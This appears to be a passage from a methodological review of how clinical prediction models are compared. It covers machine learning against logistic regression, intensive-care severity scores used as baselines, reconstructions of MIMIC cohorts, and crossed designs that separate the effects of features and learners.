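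Comparisons also favoured models whose developers were among the authors. Five of the articles introduced a new model, and in all 12 of their comparisons the new model had a higher AUROC than the Framingham score, though only PROCAM's lead exceeded 5%. Three later articles each had an author who had helped develop one of the models, and that model again did better. Developers may have been more likely to publish comparisons in which their model did better, which would produce this pattern without any manipulation.

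Siontis and colleagues acknowledge that the newer models may be better. Seven further articles came from entirely independent authors, and the older model did better in only two of them. The newer models therefore often kept their lead in independent comparisons, but seven articles are too few to distinguish real progress from optimism. The reviewers recommend that independent investigators confirm any improvement in several studies, using people whose data were not used to develop either model. Such studies were scarce at the time. In *Comparing risk prediction models*, a 2012 editorial on the review, Collins and Moons made the shortage of direct comparisons their first point.

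### Machine learning against logistic regression

The models in the Siontis review were nearly all short formulas. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) instead compared logistic regression with machine learning methods, such as random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks. It covered 71 studies, published between January 2016 and August 2017, that used both kinds of method to develop clinical prediction models. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate predictors.

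The reviewers then checked each comparison for five signs of unfairness:

- The validation was biased or unclear, for example because the authors tuned a model on all the data, including the test patients.
- The authors let the data select the variables for one type of model but not the other.
- They treated continuous variables differently, for example by cutting age into bands for only one type.
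- They considered different predictors for the two types.
- They corrected for a rare outcome in only one type.

A comparison counted as low risk only if none of the five applied, and an unclear description was enough to make it high risk. The reviewers averaged the differences on the logit scale, where logit(A) = ln(A/(1 − A)), because an AUROC can't exceed 1. The last column below converts the results back to the AUROC scale, assuming logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.75.

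| Comparisons | Number | Machine learning minus regression, logit scale (95% interval) | Machine learning AUROC if regression scores 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.81) |
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |

The average advantage of machine learning came entirely from the comparisons at high risk of bias. The comparisons at high and low risk come from different studies, which may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that bias produced the advantage. One of the five signs used to judge the risk of bias, a difference in predictors, can also produce a real gain in performance, but that gain is not due to the learning algorithm.

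The result for low-risk comparisons is also less precise than the review's title suggests. At an AUROC of 0.75, the interval includes an average advantage of about 0.03 for either machine learning or regression, which is the size of the gap in the invented comparison. An average difference of zero could also hide some problems where machine learning is clearly better and others where regression is.

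Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, criticise the review by Christodoulou and colleagues on two main grounds. It compared only AUROCs, though there was little alternative because 56 of the 71 studies (79%) did not address calibration. It also did not examine what caused the differences between studies, such as sample size, number of predictors or tuning. Christodoulou and colleagues acknowledge this second limitation and say that a study of these causes should compare different scenarios on the same datasets.

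Sample size affects these comparisons because flexible learners need more data than regression. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which random forests needed more than 20 times as many outcome events per predictor as logistic regression to perform stably. The median study in the 2019 review had eight events per predictor. The review therefore mostly covers small datasets, where regression should do well, and is less informative about databases with hundreds of thousands of records.

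The regressions were also at a disadvantage, because only seven of the 71 studies examined whether a predictor's effect was curved, and 63 did not mention interactions, where the effect of one predictor depends on another. None of the five signs covers these omissions, so a comparison could count as low risk even if its baseline was a very plain regression. Regression still matched machine learning in the low-risk group.

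Researchers also disagree about which models count as logistic regression and which as machine learning. Christodoulou and colleagues counted penalised regression, which shrinks the coefficients to limit overfitting, as logistic regression. Hu and colleagues distinguish a "machine learning–based" logistic regression, in which the data determine the strength of the penalty. Reclassifying such models could change the average difference between the categories, even though the models' predictions stay the same.

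The review offers little evidence about compact deep models. Of the 26 studies with neural networks, 22 used a single hidden layer, and the review excluded papers that introduced a new modelling method, where new deep models usually appear. It also offers little evidence on the value of using many features. Only seven studies had more than 100 predictors, and all 23 of their comparisons were at high risk of bias. The median difference in AUROC across these comparisons was −0.005, slightly in favour of regression, which does not support the claim that machine learning copes better with many predictors.

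Other reviewers have since used the five signs. *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* (2024) found that nine of 12 studies were at low risk of bias. The other three gave the machine learning model and the regression different predictors, so their results cannot show which method was better.

### Severity scores as baselines in intensive care

The invented comparison sets a compact network against a baseline with hundreds of engineered features. In intensive care, the baseline often has fewer features than the new model, because it is a severity score, a points system that staff can calculate from a few routine measurements. SAPS-II uses 17 variables, APACHE-II uses 14, and SOFA grades the function of six organ systems.

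Barboi, Tzavelis and Muhammad (2022), in *Comparison of Severity of Illness Scores and Artificial Intelligence Models*, reviewed 20 studies that compared new machine learning models with severity scores on the same data. We used the AUROCs they list to compare each study's best new model with its best severity score. The new model had the higher AUROC in all 20 studies, by a median of 0.075 (range 0.02 to 0.24). Six of the studies show how much the inputs and baselines varied.

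| New model | Features | AUROC | Severity scores on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of several learners (2015) | 17 | 0.85 | APACHE-II 0.83, SAPS-II 0.78, SOFA 0.71 |
| Neural network, Swedish national data (2019) | 8 | 0.89 | SAPS-III 0.85 |
| Ensemble of LSTMs (2019) | 50 | 0.85 | SAPS-II 0.77, APACHE-II 0.74, SOFA 0.73 |
| Ensemble of several learners (2020) | 80 | 0.93 | SAPS-II 0.81, SOFA 0.78, APACHE-II 0.73 |
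| Neural network, after heart surgery (2018) | 52 | 0.95 | SAPS-II 0.71 |
| Neural network, electrocardiogram reports (2018) | 1 | 0.99 | SAPS 0.80, APS-III 0.79, SOFA 0.73 |

The choice of baseline alone can change the conclusion. The ensemble in the first row beats SOFA by 0.14 but APACHE-II by only 0.02. Researchers also can't assume that one score is always the strongest, since APACHE-II is the best of the three in the first row and the worst in the fourth.

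SOFA is a particularly easy baseline to beat. As Barboi and colleagues note, it describes organ dysfunction and was not designed to predict death, yet nine of the 20 studies used it as a baseline. APACHE-II was designed to predict death, but it dates from the 1980s. A new model's weights are fitted to patients like those in its test set, while a severity score usually keeps weights fitted to other patients decades ago. The scores also reduce each measurement to a few points for its worst value in the first 24 hours, which leaves out most of how it changed over time. Some of the new models also had longer observation windows.

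The median number of variables in the new models was 21, not many more than in SAPS-II, so fixed weights and coarse points may lower the severity scores' performance as much as the number of variables does. The comparisons cannot separate these effects, because no severity score in the table has both the same variables and the same fitting data as the model that beat it. Feature counts can also be misleading. The last network in the table is listed with one feature, the text of an electrocardiogram report, but that text can contain many facts. An AUROC of 0.99 from such a source should prompt a check for leakage.

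Barboi and colleagues concluded that their results could not be generalised, because death rates in the studies ranged from 8% to 56% and sampling error explained almost none of the variation in AUROC between studies. They also could not know how many machine learning models had lost to a severity score and gone unpublished, so machine learning's 20 wins out of 20 may partly reflect which results were published.

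*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* (2026), a more recent review of models for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, found a less uniform pattern. Machine learning models usually matched or beat the best conventional score on the same cohort, but in one comparison APACHE-II was slightly better than a gradient boosting model at predicting a combination of clinical improvement and chronic critical illness. Most of the studies did not report the uncertainty of the difference between two AUROCs measured on the same patients.

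### Reviews that average across different patients

Some recent reviews average the performance of each type of model across different studies, which loses the advantage of comparing models on the same patients. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (2026) did this for models that predict whether the digestive tract will leak where surgeons rejoined it in stomach cancer surgery. The pooled AUROC was 0.846 for two machine learning studies and 0.775 for four regression studies. The two averages come from separate studies, so the difference of 0.07 resembles the invented comparison of cohorts A and B. With six studies, the difference was also not statistically significant (P = 0.09), and the reviewers call it exploratory.

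Such averages can even rank model types in the opposite order from direct comparisons. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) covers models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even though doctors reopen the blocked artery. Across studies, the mean AUROC was 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning and deep learning. But the reviewers also cite studies that tested both types, in which machine learning did slightly better. The machine learning AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.98, compared with 0.78 to 0.87 for regression. The reviewers attribute the wide range to small samples and overfitting, but differences between the patients could also contribute.

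For deep learning, the most favourable recent evidence comes from cancer survival. *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* (2025) included 196 studies, 83 of which used deep learning. Only 39 of the 196 were comparable enough for its analysis. Machine learning improved predictions in almost all cancer types, and deep learning and multi-task methods, which learn several outcomes at once, seemed to do best. However, only a minority of papers reported those gains. Deep learning may well have an advantage here, especially with large and complex data, but the size of that advantage is hard to judge because studies did not consistently compare their models with conventional survival models.

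Reviews can also introduce errors. *Accuracy and clinical effectiveness of risk prediction tools for pressure injury occurrence* (2025) assessed reviews of models that predict bedsores. One combined 14 machine learning models into a summary AUROC of 0.94, although 16 of its 18 studies were at high risk of bias. Another gave summaries of up to 0.95 without reporting which of its figures came from the data used to develop the models. If some did, those summaries partly measure how well the models fit the patients they were developed on. Each of these two reviews met only 6 of 15 criteria on a standard quality checklist.

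### What the guidelines ask for

The TRIPOD+AI guideline (2024) lists 27 items that authors should report when they develop or test a prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. Several items are relevant to comparisons. Authors should describe every step of model building, including tuning, name the measures they use to compare models, and report any differences between the development and test data in setting, inclusion rules, outcome and predictors. This would let a reader spot most of the five signs of unfairness. But TRIPOD+AI only covers reporting, so a paper can follow it completely and still describe an unfair comparison.

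PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for judging studies of prediction models. It has separate sets of questions for developing and testing a model, which cover the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Reviewers apply it to one model at a time, so two models can both get good ratings even if one had far better inputs or they were tested on different patients.

Using the original PROBAST, Barboi and colleagues rated 13 of the 20 intensive care studies at high risk of bias, mainly for lack of external validation. They rated the heart surgery network at low risk because its developers had tested it on 5,989 outside patients, where its AUROC was 0.81 instead of 0.95. That rating is reasonable for the network, but it does not cover whether SAPS-II, with an AUROC of 0.71, was a fair baseline for a model with 52 features and new measurements every 30 minutes.

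*Systematic review identifies the design and methodological conduct of studies* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2023) found no calibration measure for 494 of 522 machine learning models (95%). An earlier review from the same project, *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* (2021), rated most machine learning studies at high risk of bias because of small samples, poor handling of missing data and failure to deal with overfitting. For 40% of the models, the papers did not report whether the people assessing the outcome knew the predictor values. Both reviews cover papers published before the new guidelines, so they measure the problem the guidelines address, not the guidelines' effect.

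## Rebuilding published patient groups and rerunning simple models

A researcher with access to the database used in a paper can run a baseline that the paper left out. The researcher selects patients by the paper's inclusion rules, computes a simple set of features, fits a standard learner and compares its AUROC with the published one. If the simple model does as well, the published model's extra complexity may not have helped. That conclusion depends on the rebuilt cohort containing the same patients as the original, but a written description often fits many different cohorts.

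### One database, 38 mortality experiments

Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, did this for models that predict death from MIMIC data. They started from 328 studies that used the database, added some from reference lists, and kept 28 that predicted death, reported an AUROC and had inclusion rules they could follow. Some papers varied the time window, outcome or inclusion rules, which gave 38 experiments. They rebuilt every cohort in MIMIC-III, including those from papers that had used its smaller predecessor, MIMIC-II.

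Johnson and colleagues used simple features. For vital signs such as heart rate, they took the first, last, lowest and highest value in the original study's time window. For laboratory tests, they took the first and last value and searched an extra 24 hours back, because staff order these tests less often. They added total urine output and some values of the Glasgow coma scale, and left out treatments. They then fitted a logistic regression and a gradient boosting model without tuning either. They evaluated both with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the patients into five parts and tests a model on each part after fitting it to the other four.

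Gradient boosting equalled or beat the published AUROC in 82% of cases, and logistic regression did so in 64%. These percentages match the 22 experiments on death in hospital, where gradient boosting did so in 18 and logistic regression in 14. Across all 38 experiments, the researchers' listed AUROCs give 32 for gradient boosting (84%) and 27 for logistic regression (71%).

The cohorts were much harder to reproduce. Johnson and colleagues report that half of the rebuilt cohorts differed in size from the originals by at least 25%, although the sizes they list give 17 of 38. In the worst case, the original paper reported 10,202 patients and the rebuilt cohort had 21,969. Only three of the 28 papers had openly available code.

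Gradient boosting's AUROC ranged from 0.790 to 0.982 across the 22 in-hospital experiments. The learner and the method for building its features stayed the same, so this spread comes from differences in the patients and time windows.

### Where the rebuilt cohorts went astray

| Published model | Patients or stays, reported / rebuilt | Death rate, reported / rebuilt | Published AUROC | Gradient boosting | Logistic regression |
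|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, PhysioNet 2012 data | 4,000 / 4,000 | 13.9% / 14.4% | 0.842 | 0.846 | 0.827 |
| Tree ensemble, PhysioNet 2012 data | 4,000 / 4,000 | not listed / 14.4% | 0.860 | 0.846 | 0.827 |
| Recurrent network, MIMIC-III benchmark | 42,276 / 45,493 | not listed / 10.5% | 0.863 | 0.941 | 0.929 |
| AutoTriage, medical intensive care | 9,683 / 18,396 | 10.7% / 14.7% | 0.880 | 0.933 | 0.911 |
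| Neural network, acute kidney injury | 1,400 / 4,741 | 30.7% / 23.9% | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.871 |
| Bayesian network, subarachnoid haemorrhage | 223 / 350 | 25.6% / 24.9% | 0.958 | 0.893 | 0.829 |
| Regression, death within 30 days of leaving intensive care | 10,066 / 10,696 | 17.0% / 6.4% | 0.879 | 0.855 | 0.848 |
| Model using clinical notes, death within a year of leaving hospital | 19,308 / 28,172 | 3.3% / 29.8% | 0.743 | 0.845 | 0.820 |

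The first two rows use data from a 2012 competition run by PhysioNet, the site that distributes MIMIC. The organisers had already chosen the patients, 12,000 stays of at least 48 hours in three sets of 4,000, so nobody had to interpret inclusion rules. Four of the 38 experiments used a set of this kind. Their published AUROCs were 0.818, 0.842, 0.846 and 0.860, against 0.846 for a simple gradient boosting model. With the cohort fixed, gradient boosting's median lead was only 0.002, compared with 0.042 in the other 18 in-hospital experiments.

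The lead of 0.004 in the first row is also too small to mean much, because the recurrent network's AUROC in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* had a standard deviation of 0.012. In the second row, the competition's winning entry, by a team that included Johnson, beat the simple model by 0.014. Even here, the patient groups may not match exactly. The death rates of 13.9% and 14.4% differ by about 20 deaths in 4,000 patients, which could reflect a different set of 4,000 patients or a different record of who died.

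The third row is a worse match than it looks, because 42,276 is the total number of stays in the benchmark, and its mortality task uses only the half that lasted at least 48 hours. Later users of the benchmark apply the same rule, for example in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025). Johnson and colleagues do not list this rule among their criteria for this experiment. If they did not apply it, their cohort included patients who died at, for example, hour 30, and the 48-hour window would contain those patients' last measurements before death. A model can easily rank these patients as high-risk, which would explain much of the 0.078 lead.

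The same problem probably explains gradient boosting's largest lead in the study, which was over the 72-hour version of Caballero Barajas and Akella's 2015 model. As the window grew from 24 to 48 to 72 hours, the published AUROC fell from 0.866 to 0.799 to 0.739, while gradient boosting's rose from 0.906 to 0.923 to 0.931. The rebuilt cohort had the same size and death rate for all three windows, so Johnson and colleagues apparently did not drop patients who died or left before the window closed.

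The original kidney injury study, *A Database-driven Decision Support System* (Celi, Galvin and colleagues, 2012), included 1,400 patients who had all survived at least 72 hours in intensive care. Johnson and colleagues list only the diagnosis code as a criterion, and their cohort was more than three times as large. In the original study, logistic regression scored 0.738 and the neural network scored 0.875. Logistic regression scored 0.871 in the rebuilt version, so it appears to match the network in the table, even though it scored 0.137 lower when both models were run on the same patients. The patients in the rebuilt cohort may have been easier to rank, or the simple features may have been better than the 21 variables that an automatic procedure selected for the original models. These results can't show which explanation is correct.

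The haemorrhage study is one of six experiments in which the published model outperformed gradient boosting. It had 223 patients, of whom 57 died, and Celi and colleagues tested their models on only 73 of them, with about 19 deaths. With so few patients, the usual approximation gives an AUROC of 0.958 a 95% margin of about ±0.065, so the interval extends almost to the 0.893 from the rebuilt cohort. The rebuilt cohort also differed from the original, because one of the two diagnosis codes also covers other bleeding after head injuries and MIMIC-III includes four more years of admissions than MIMIC-II. Untuned gradient boosting also does poorly on small samples, so its lower score here is weak evidence that the published model was better.

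Johnson and colleagues describe the cohort in the seventh row as one of their most faithful reconstructions, because a doctoral thesis documented the original in detail. Its size was within 7% of the original, but its death rate was 6.4% instead of 17.0%. One possible cause is the rule that patients be "full code", meaning that they had no limits on resuscitation. This rule removes few patients if applied at admission, but many of those who die if applied to the whole stay. Two other experiments used rules based on the same thesis, and the published model outperformed gradient boosting in all three.

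The original study in the last row probably excluded patients who died in hospital, since its outcome was death after discharge. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this rule may have seemed too obvious to write down. Without it, the rebuilt cohort counted deaths in hospital as deaths within a year, so both its patients and its outcome differed from the original study's.

### Why the 82% does not show that features matter more than learners

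Johnson and colleagues think their result suggests that extracting data from the record is important and that researchers often neglect it in favour of the model. They concede that the difficulty of rebuilding the cohorts confounds the comparison. They also concede that many of the 28 papers had another aim, such as finding groups of similar patients, and used mortality prediction only as a "sanity check", so there was little reason to maximise the AUROC.

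A further limit is that each experiment changed the patients, the variables, the summaries of those variables, the learner and the validation method all at once. To measure the effect of the features, the researchers would have had to fit the published learner to their simple features, or their own learners to the published ones, on the same patients, but they varied only the learner on its own. Gradient boosting beat logistic regression in all 38 experiments, on the same patients and features, by a median of 0.019. This is evidence that the learner has some effect, at least when neither model is tuned.

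The results support the narrower claim that most of the papers had not shown their model was better than a simple one, because an untuned model with a short list of features often reached a similar score on roughly similar patients. In *Real-time mortality prediction in the Intensive Care Unit*, Johnson and Mark fitted gradient boosting to 148 features of the same simple kind from 50,488 stays and reached an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.896 for logistic regression. Their 0.927 was higher than the published AUROCs they listed, but they declined to call it the state of the art because the other studies had used different cohorts.

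### AutoTriage, rebuilt twice

AutoTriage, which Calvert and colleagues published in 2016, predicts death 12 hours ahead in a medical intensive care unit. It uses eight routine measurements, including heart rate, blood oxygen and temperature, recorded over five hours. The study included adults in the medical unit who had at least one observation of every measurement and a stay of 17 to 500 hours. Johnson and colleagues applied their reading of these rules and got 18,396 stays instead of the published 9,683.

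*Artificial intelligence forecasting mortality at an intensive care unit* (Nistal-Nuño, 2021) applied the same selection rules one step at a time and compared the number of remaining stays with the original count after each step. The counts matched until the last two steps, where a later version of the database and the decision to use only temperatures recorded in Celsius changed the total. The final cohort had 9,893 stays, 210 more than the original. This check was possible because the original count was published for each step, so researchers can find which rule to reread when their numbers differ.

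Nistal-Nuño also used AutoTriage's eight variables, and gradient boosting reached 0.89 against the published 0.88, so the lead of 0.053 in the earlier rebuild shrank to 0.01. With a test set of 1,979 stays, the sampling margin on the 0.89 alone is about ±0.025. The 0.89 may also be slightly too high, because Nistal-Nuño describes a training set and a test set but no validation set for choosing the model's settings.

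The logistic regression results differ more sharply. Regression scored 0.911 with the features of Johnson and colleagues, above AutoTriage's 0.88, but only 0.806 with hourly values of the eight variables, 0.074 below AutoTriage. AutoTriage also uses trends over time and correlations between measurements, so its lead over the regression on hourly values weakly suggests that these engineered features helped. The evidence is weak because the 0.88 comes from the original paper, not from a rerun on Nistal-Nuño's test patients. Both studies also set the prediction time by counting back from death or discharge, so neither regression score would hold on a ward.

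### Seven yes-or-no answers

Rebuilding a cohort is easier when the data come as a single public table. In *Stronger Baseline Models*, Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues (2024) picked five well-cited clinical papers whose data they could obtain or request, and asked how a well-built simple model would have done. They call a baseline strong if practitioners can interpret it directly and its builders have tuned it for the task and judged it by suitable measures. Tuning a regression could mean adding curved terms or products of two variables, or giving more weight to the rarer outcome.

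One of the papers predicted covid-19 test results from yes-or-no inputs recorded by the Israeli health ministry: sex, age of 60 or over, contact with an infected person, cough, fever, sore throat, shortness of breath and headache. Wolfrath and colleagues count seven inputs but list these eight. The paper's gradient boosting model was trained on about 50,000 people tested in late March 2020 and evaluated on about 50,000 tested the following week. Its reported AUROC was 0.90, with no baseline for comparison. Wolfrath and colleagues refitted gradient boosting on the same data and got 0.91. A logistic regression with quadratic terms and weighted outcomes performed almost as well, with slightly lower AUROC and AUPRC and slightly higher accuracy and specificity.

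The choice of learning algorithm mattered so little here because seven yes-or-no inputs allow only 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so the best possible model is a table of 128 risks. With 50,000 training records, both gradient boosting and a regression that includes products of pairs of inputs can come close to that table. This result doesn't carry over to hourly measurements from intensive care, where the number of possible combinations is practically unlimited. The rerun also shows that scores can differ for reasons other than the algorithm. The refitted gradient boosting model had an AUPRC of 0.72, against 0.66 in the original paper, although it used the same algorithm and data.

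The other case studies were less uniform:

- **Heart disease.** A transformer, a type of neural network, had a published accuracy of 96% on a dataset of 303 patients. The recreated version reached 90% and logistic regression 87%. With a test set of about 30 people, that difference is one patient.
- **Death after stomach cancer surgery.** An ensemble chosen by automated search had an AUROC of 0.77, against 0.75 for logistic regression.
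- **Death from covid-19.** An autoencoder had a published AUROC of about 0.7. Weighted logistic regression reached about 0.83. The original authors had trained the autoencoder only on survivors, to flag anyone unusual, so it learned nothing directly from the deaths. The regression used them.
- **Sepsis.** The researchers ran no new model because the test hospital's data were not public.

Wolfrath and colleagues recreated some published models from their descriptions and do not claim that the copies are identical. They chose the five papers as typical examples, not as a random sample, so the four reruns cannot show how often a simple model would match a more complex one. Their argument excludes images and free text, where learned features are more practical.

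### Can a written description define a cohort?

The mismatches in MIMIC could have come from carelessly written papers or careless rebuilding. *Reproducible variability* (Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues, 2023) tested a case where neither was likely. The researchers chose a study of diabetes drugs because its paper described the methods unusually fully, and worked with its first author to write a master version of the cohort. Nine teams, each with at least one data specialist and one epidemiologist or clinician, then rebuilt the cohort from the paper. All nine received the same diagnosis and drug codes and used the same software, so only their reading of the rules could differ.

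The master cohort had 6,196 patients, and the teams' cohorts had between 2,159 and 63,619. Agreement between a team's cohort and the master cohort was the number of patients in both divided by the number in either. The median agreement was 9.4%, and the highest was 35.4%. On average, a team matched the master version on four of ten inclusion criteria.

One criterion required at least one inpatient or two outpatient encounters with diabetes and lung disease in the year before treatment, based on diagnoses or dispensed drugs. The teams coded it in four ways, all reasonable readings of the wording but none identical to the master version. They disagreed about whether a dispensed drug counted on its own or only as part of a visit, whether one visit had to involve both diseases, and whether to include the day treatment started.

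Both this study and a larger one examined drug effects rather than prediction. Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data*, reproduced 150 published studies using the same databases as the originals. In 21% of them, the rebuilt cohort was less than half or more than twice the original size. The original and reproduced drug effects still agreed well, with a correlation of 0.85, and the agreement was about as good whether or not the sample sizes matched. This agreement is reassuring for drug studies but does not extend to AUROCs, because a hazard ratio compares two groups within one cohort, so a change in cohort membership can affect both groups alike, whereas an AUROC shifts with the case mix.

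### Code sharing and recent reproductions

Ostropolets and colleagues recommend sharing the code that selects the patients, which would remove the ambiguity. Their nine teams all had software for writing machine-readable cohort definitions, but it did not help because each team still had to translate the same sentences. Such definitions help when the original researchers publish them, and few did in the period these studies cover. Wang and colleagues found a reference to analysis code for 7% of the studies they reproduced, and they had to make assumptions about the main design choices for all but three of 250 papers.

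Recent work suggests the problem persists. *Assessing the reproducibility of American College of Surgeons National Surgical Quality Improvement* reran registry studies of smoking and joint replacement and found large variation in sample sizes, effect estimates and conclusions despite identical datasets. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025) reports that loosely specified cohorts and unpublished preprocessing scripts still hinder MIMIC research. It also cites sample sizes that differ by 25% or more, but this figure probably comes from Johnson and colleagues and so is not new evidence.

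Two 2026 reproductions avoided much of the cohort problem by using public datasets, but ran into problems with preprocessing instead. *The C-index illusion* (2026) refitted three published survival models, following each paper's features, data split and settings as far as the text allowed. The C-index is the counterpart of the AUROC for time-to-event outcomes. All three refits met the researchers' criterion for matching the published results, though they set that criterion only after seeing the results. They still had to fill in undocumented choices, and they argue that a score which depends on such choices is fragile. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) re-examined a comparison with a published accuracy of 99.16%. The original report omitted details needed for an exact copy, so the researchers tested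 three sets of features with three treatments of missing data. They estimated every preprocessing step from the training patients alone.

Shared code can also leave out the steps needed to rebuild the patient group. The developers of GT-BEHRT, a neural network for health records, released their model. *Translational Gaps in Graph Transformers for Longitudinal EHR Prediction* (2026) credits them for this but asks for runnable cohort scripts, patient counts at each exclusion step and complete settings. With the network alone, another team can train the same architecture but cannot tell whether it has the same patients. Guideline writers are working on the issue through TRIPOD-Code, a planned companion to the TRIPOD reporting guidelines. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) uses TRIPOD-Code's definitions to survey current practice.

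None of these studies measures whether rebuilt cohorts became more accurate after authors began sharing code, so the size of any improvement is unknown. The best evidence that sharing code would help is indirect. A later researcher using AutoTriage's step counts came within about 2% of the original cohort size, and the 2012 competition supplied fixed patient sets, so researchers had no selection rules to interpret. Even shared code may not reproduce a cohort if the data have changed. Wang and colleagues reran a study of sedatives under the same data licence as the original authors, but the provider had since added more elderly patients and more complete death records to the older years of data. The rebuilt cohort was larger, older and sicker, and even the original code would have selected different patients from the updated data.

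## Experiments that vary features and model type on the same patients

A team that holds the patients' records can run every model itself, so it does not need to rebuild another paper's cohort. It fixes one matched cohort and one shared split, then fits every learner to every feature set, which is called a crossed, or factorial, design. Two learners and two feature sets require four models. A paper that compares a new network on its own inputs with an older learner on engineered features has fitted at most two of these four.

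### Splitting the invented gap

In the invented comparison, a deep network with compact inputs scored 0.860 on cohort A, and an earlier paper reported 0.830 for gradient boosting with hundreds of engineered features on cohort B. Suppose the team now fits all four combinations on cohort A and gets these AUROCs:

| Features | Gradient boosting | Deep network | Network minus boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
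| Compact | 0.840 | 0.860 | +0.020 |
| Full | 0.865 | 0.870 | +0.005 |
| Full minus compact | +0.025 | +0.010 | |

The score the published comparison lacked is 0.865, for boosting with full features on cohort A. With it, the team can split the gap of 0.030:

0.860 − 0.830 = (0.860 − 0.865) + (0.865 − 0.830) = −0.005 + 0.035.

On the same patients, the compact network is 0.005 worse than the baseline it seemed to beat. The change of cohort accounts for +0.035, which is more than the published gap. That figure also includes the effects of anything else that differed between the two papers' boosting runs, such as the outcome definition, tuning and chance. It was measured only for boosting, and the network might gain more or less from the same change of patients. The team would need cohort B's records to find out.

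The −0.005 difference is between two whole systems. To find out how much of it comes from the learner, a researcher has to change one component at a time, and the answer depends on the order. If the researcher starts from boosting with full features and switches to compact features first, the score falls by 0.025, then rises by 0.020 with the switch to the network. If the researcher switches to the network first, the score rises by 0.005, then falls by 0.010 with the switch to compact features. The total change is −0.005 in both orders, but the network adds 0.020 in the first and 0.005 in the second.

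Neither order is more correct. The learner's effect differs by 0.015 between the two feature sets, an interaction in statistical terms. Averaging over the orders, as the Shapley value does, assigns +0.0125 to the learner and −0.0175 to the compact features. These figures sum to the total difference, but neither describes a change that anyone could make to a real model. It is more informative to report all four scores and state that the network's advantage is 0.020 with compact features and 0.005 with full ones.

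Some of the differences among the four scores could also be due to chance. Suppose the test set is the size of the MIMIC-III benchmark's, for which the margin of error on the difference between two models' AUROCs was about ±0.034 when they were tested on separate groups of patients. If both models run on the same patients and their AUROCs have a correlation of 0.8 across resampled test sets, the margin shrinks to about ±0.015. The network's lead of 0.020 is then outside the margin, but the differences of 0.005 are well within it.

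### The limit set by the inputs

Both learners in the invented table score higher with the full features. The full set may include variables that the compact set lacks, such as a laboratory test, or values recalculated from the same variables, like the 714 numbers that Harutyunyan and colleagues computed from 17 variables. Only new variables can raise the best score that any learner could reach.

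A small invented example shows why. Suppose the only variable is blood pressure, recorded as low, normal or high.

| Blood pressure | Among 100 patients who died | Among 100 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 10 |
| Normal | 30 | 80 |
| High | 30 | 10 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The best rule flags low and high pressure, the two levels that are more common among patients who died than among survivors. Its sensitivity is 0.70, its specificity is 0.80 and its balanced accuracy is 0.75. No learner can do better with this variable, because a rule can only choose which of the three levels to flag.

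A logistic regression that takes pressure as a single number can do worse, because it must flag either everyone below a cut-off or everyone above it. Its best rule flags only low pressure, with a balanced accuracy of (0.40 + 0.90)/2 = 0.65. If a researcher adds a feature that equals 1 whenever pressure is outside the normal range, the regression can reach 0.75, even though the feature adds no information to the pressure reading. Gradient boosting would find both cut-offs by itself, so the same feature would not improve it. Features and model type can therefore interact even when the information stays the same.

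Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues (2026), in *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*, put this in general form. Let p₁(x) be the share of patients with the outcome who have the record x, and p₀(x) the share of patients without it. The best possible balanced accuracy is

ceiling = ½ + ¼ Σ |p₁(x) − p₀(x)|,

summed over all possible records. In the example this is ½ + ¼(0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.75. The ceiling minus the balanced accuracy that a model achieves is its learner gap. Computing features cannot raise the ceiling, because anyone who applies a rule to computed features is also applying a rule to the original record, with the computation as its first step. The same reasoning covers the AUROC, since a ranking by computed features is also a ranking by the record. It only works if the features come from the data that the other learner receives. A minimum taken over every blood pressure reading can hold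 information that is missing from a series of hourly last values.

The ceiling is easy to count with three levels of one variable, but in a real hospital database nearly every patient's record is unique. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore estimate it from a fitted model's predicted risks on held-out patients. They first adjust the risks to a population in which half the patients have the outcome. If r is the adjusted risk, the estimate is

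estimated ceiling = ½(1 + average of |2r − 1|).

The further the risks lie from 50%, the higher the estimate.

They applied this to 99,343 hospital stays of 69,990 people with diabetes, 11.4% of which were followed by readmission within 30 days. Gradient boosting achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.6223, against an estimated ceiling of 0.6225. They conclude that low scores on this task, including a published AUROC of 0.667, mostly reflect the limits of the recorded variables rather than a failure of the algorithm.

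| Learner | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Estimated ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.6468 | 0.6016 | 0.6055 | 0.0039 |
| Random forest | 0.6648 | 0.5349 | 0.6211 | 0.0861 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.6692 | 0.6223 | 0.6225 | 0.0002 |
| Plain neural network | 0.5925 | 0.5146 | 0.5673 | 0.0527 |

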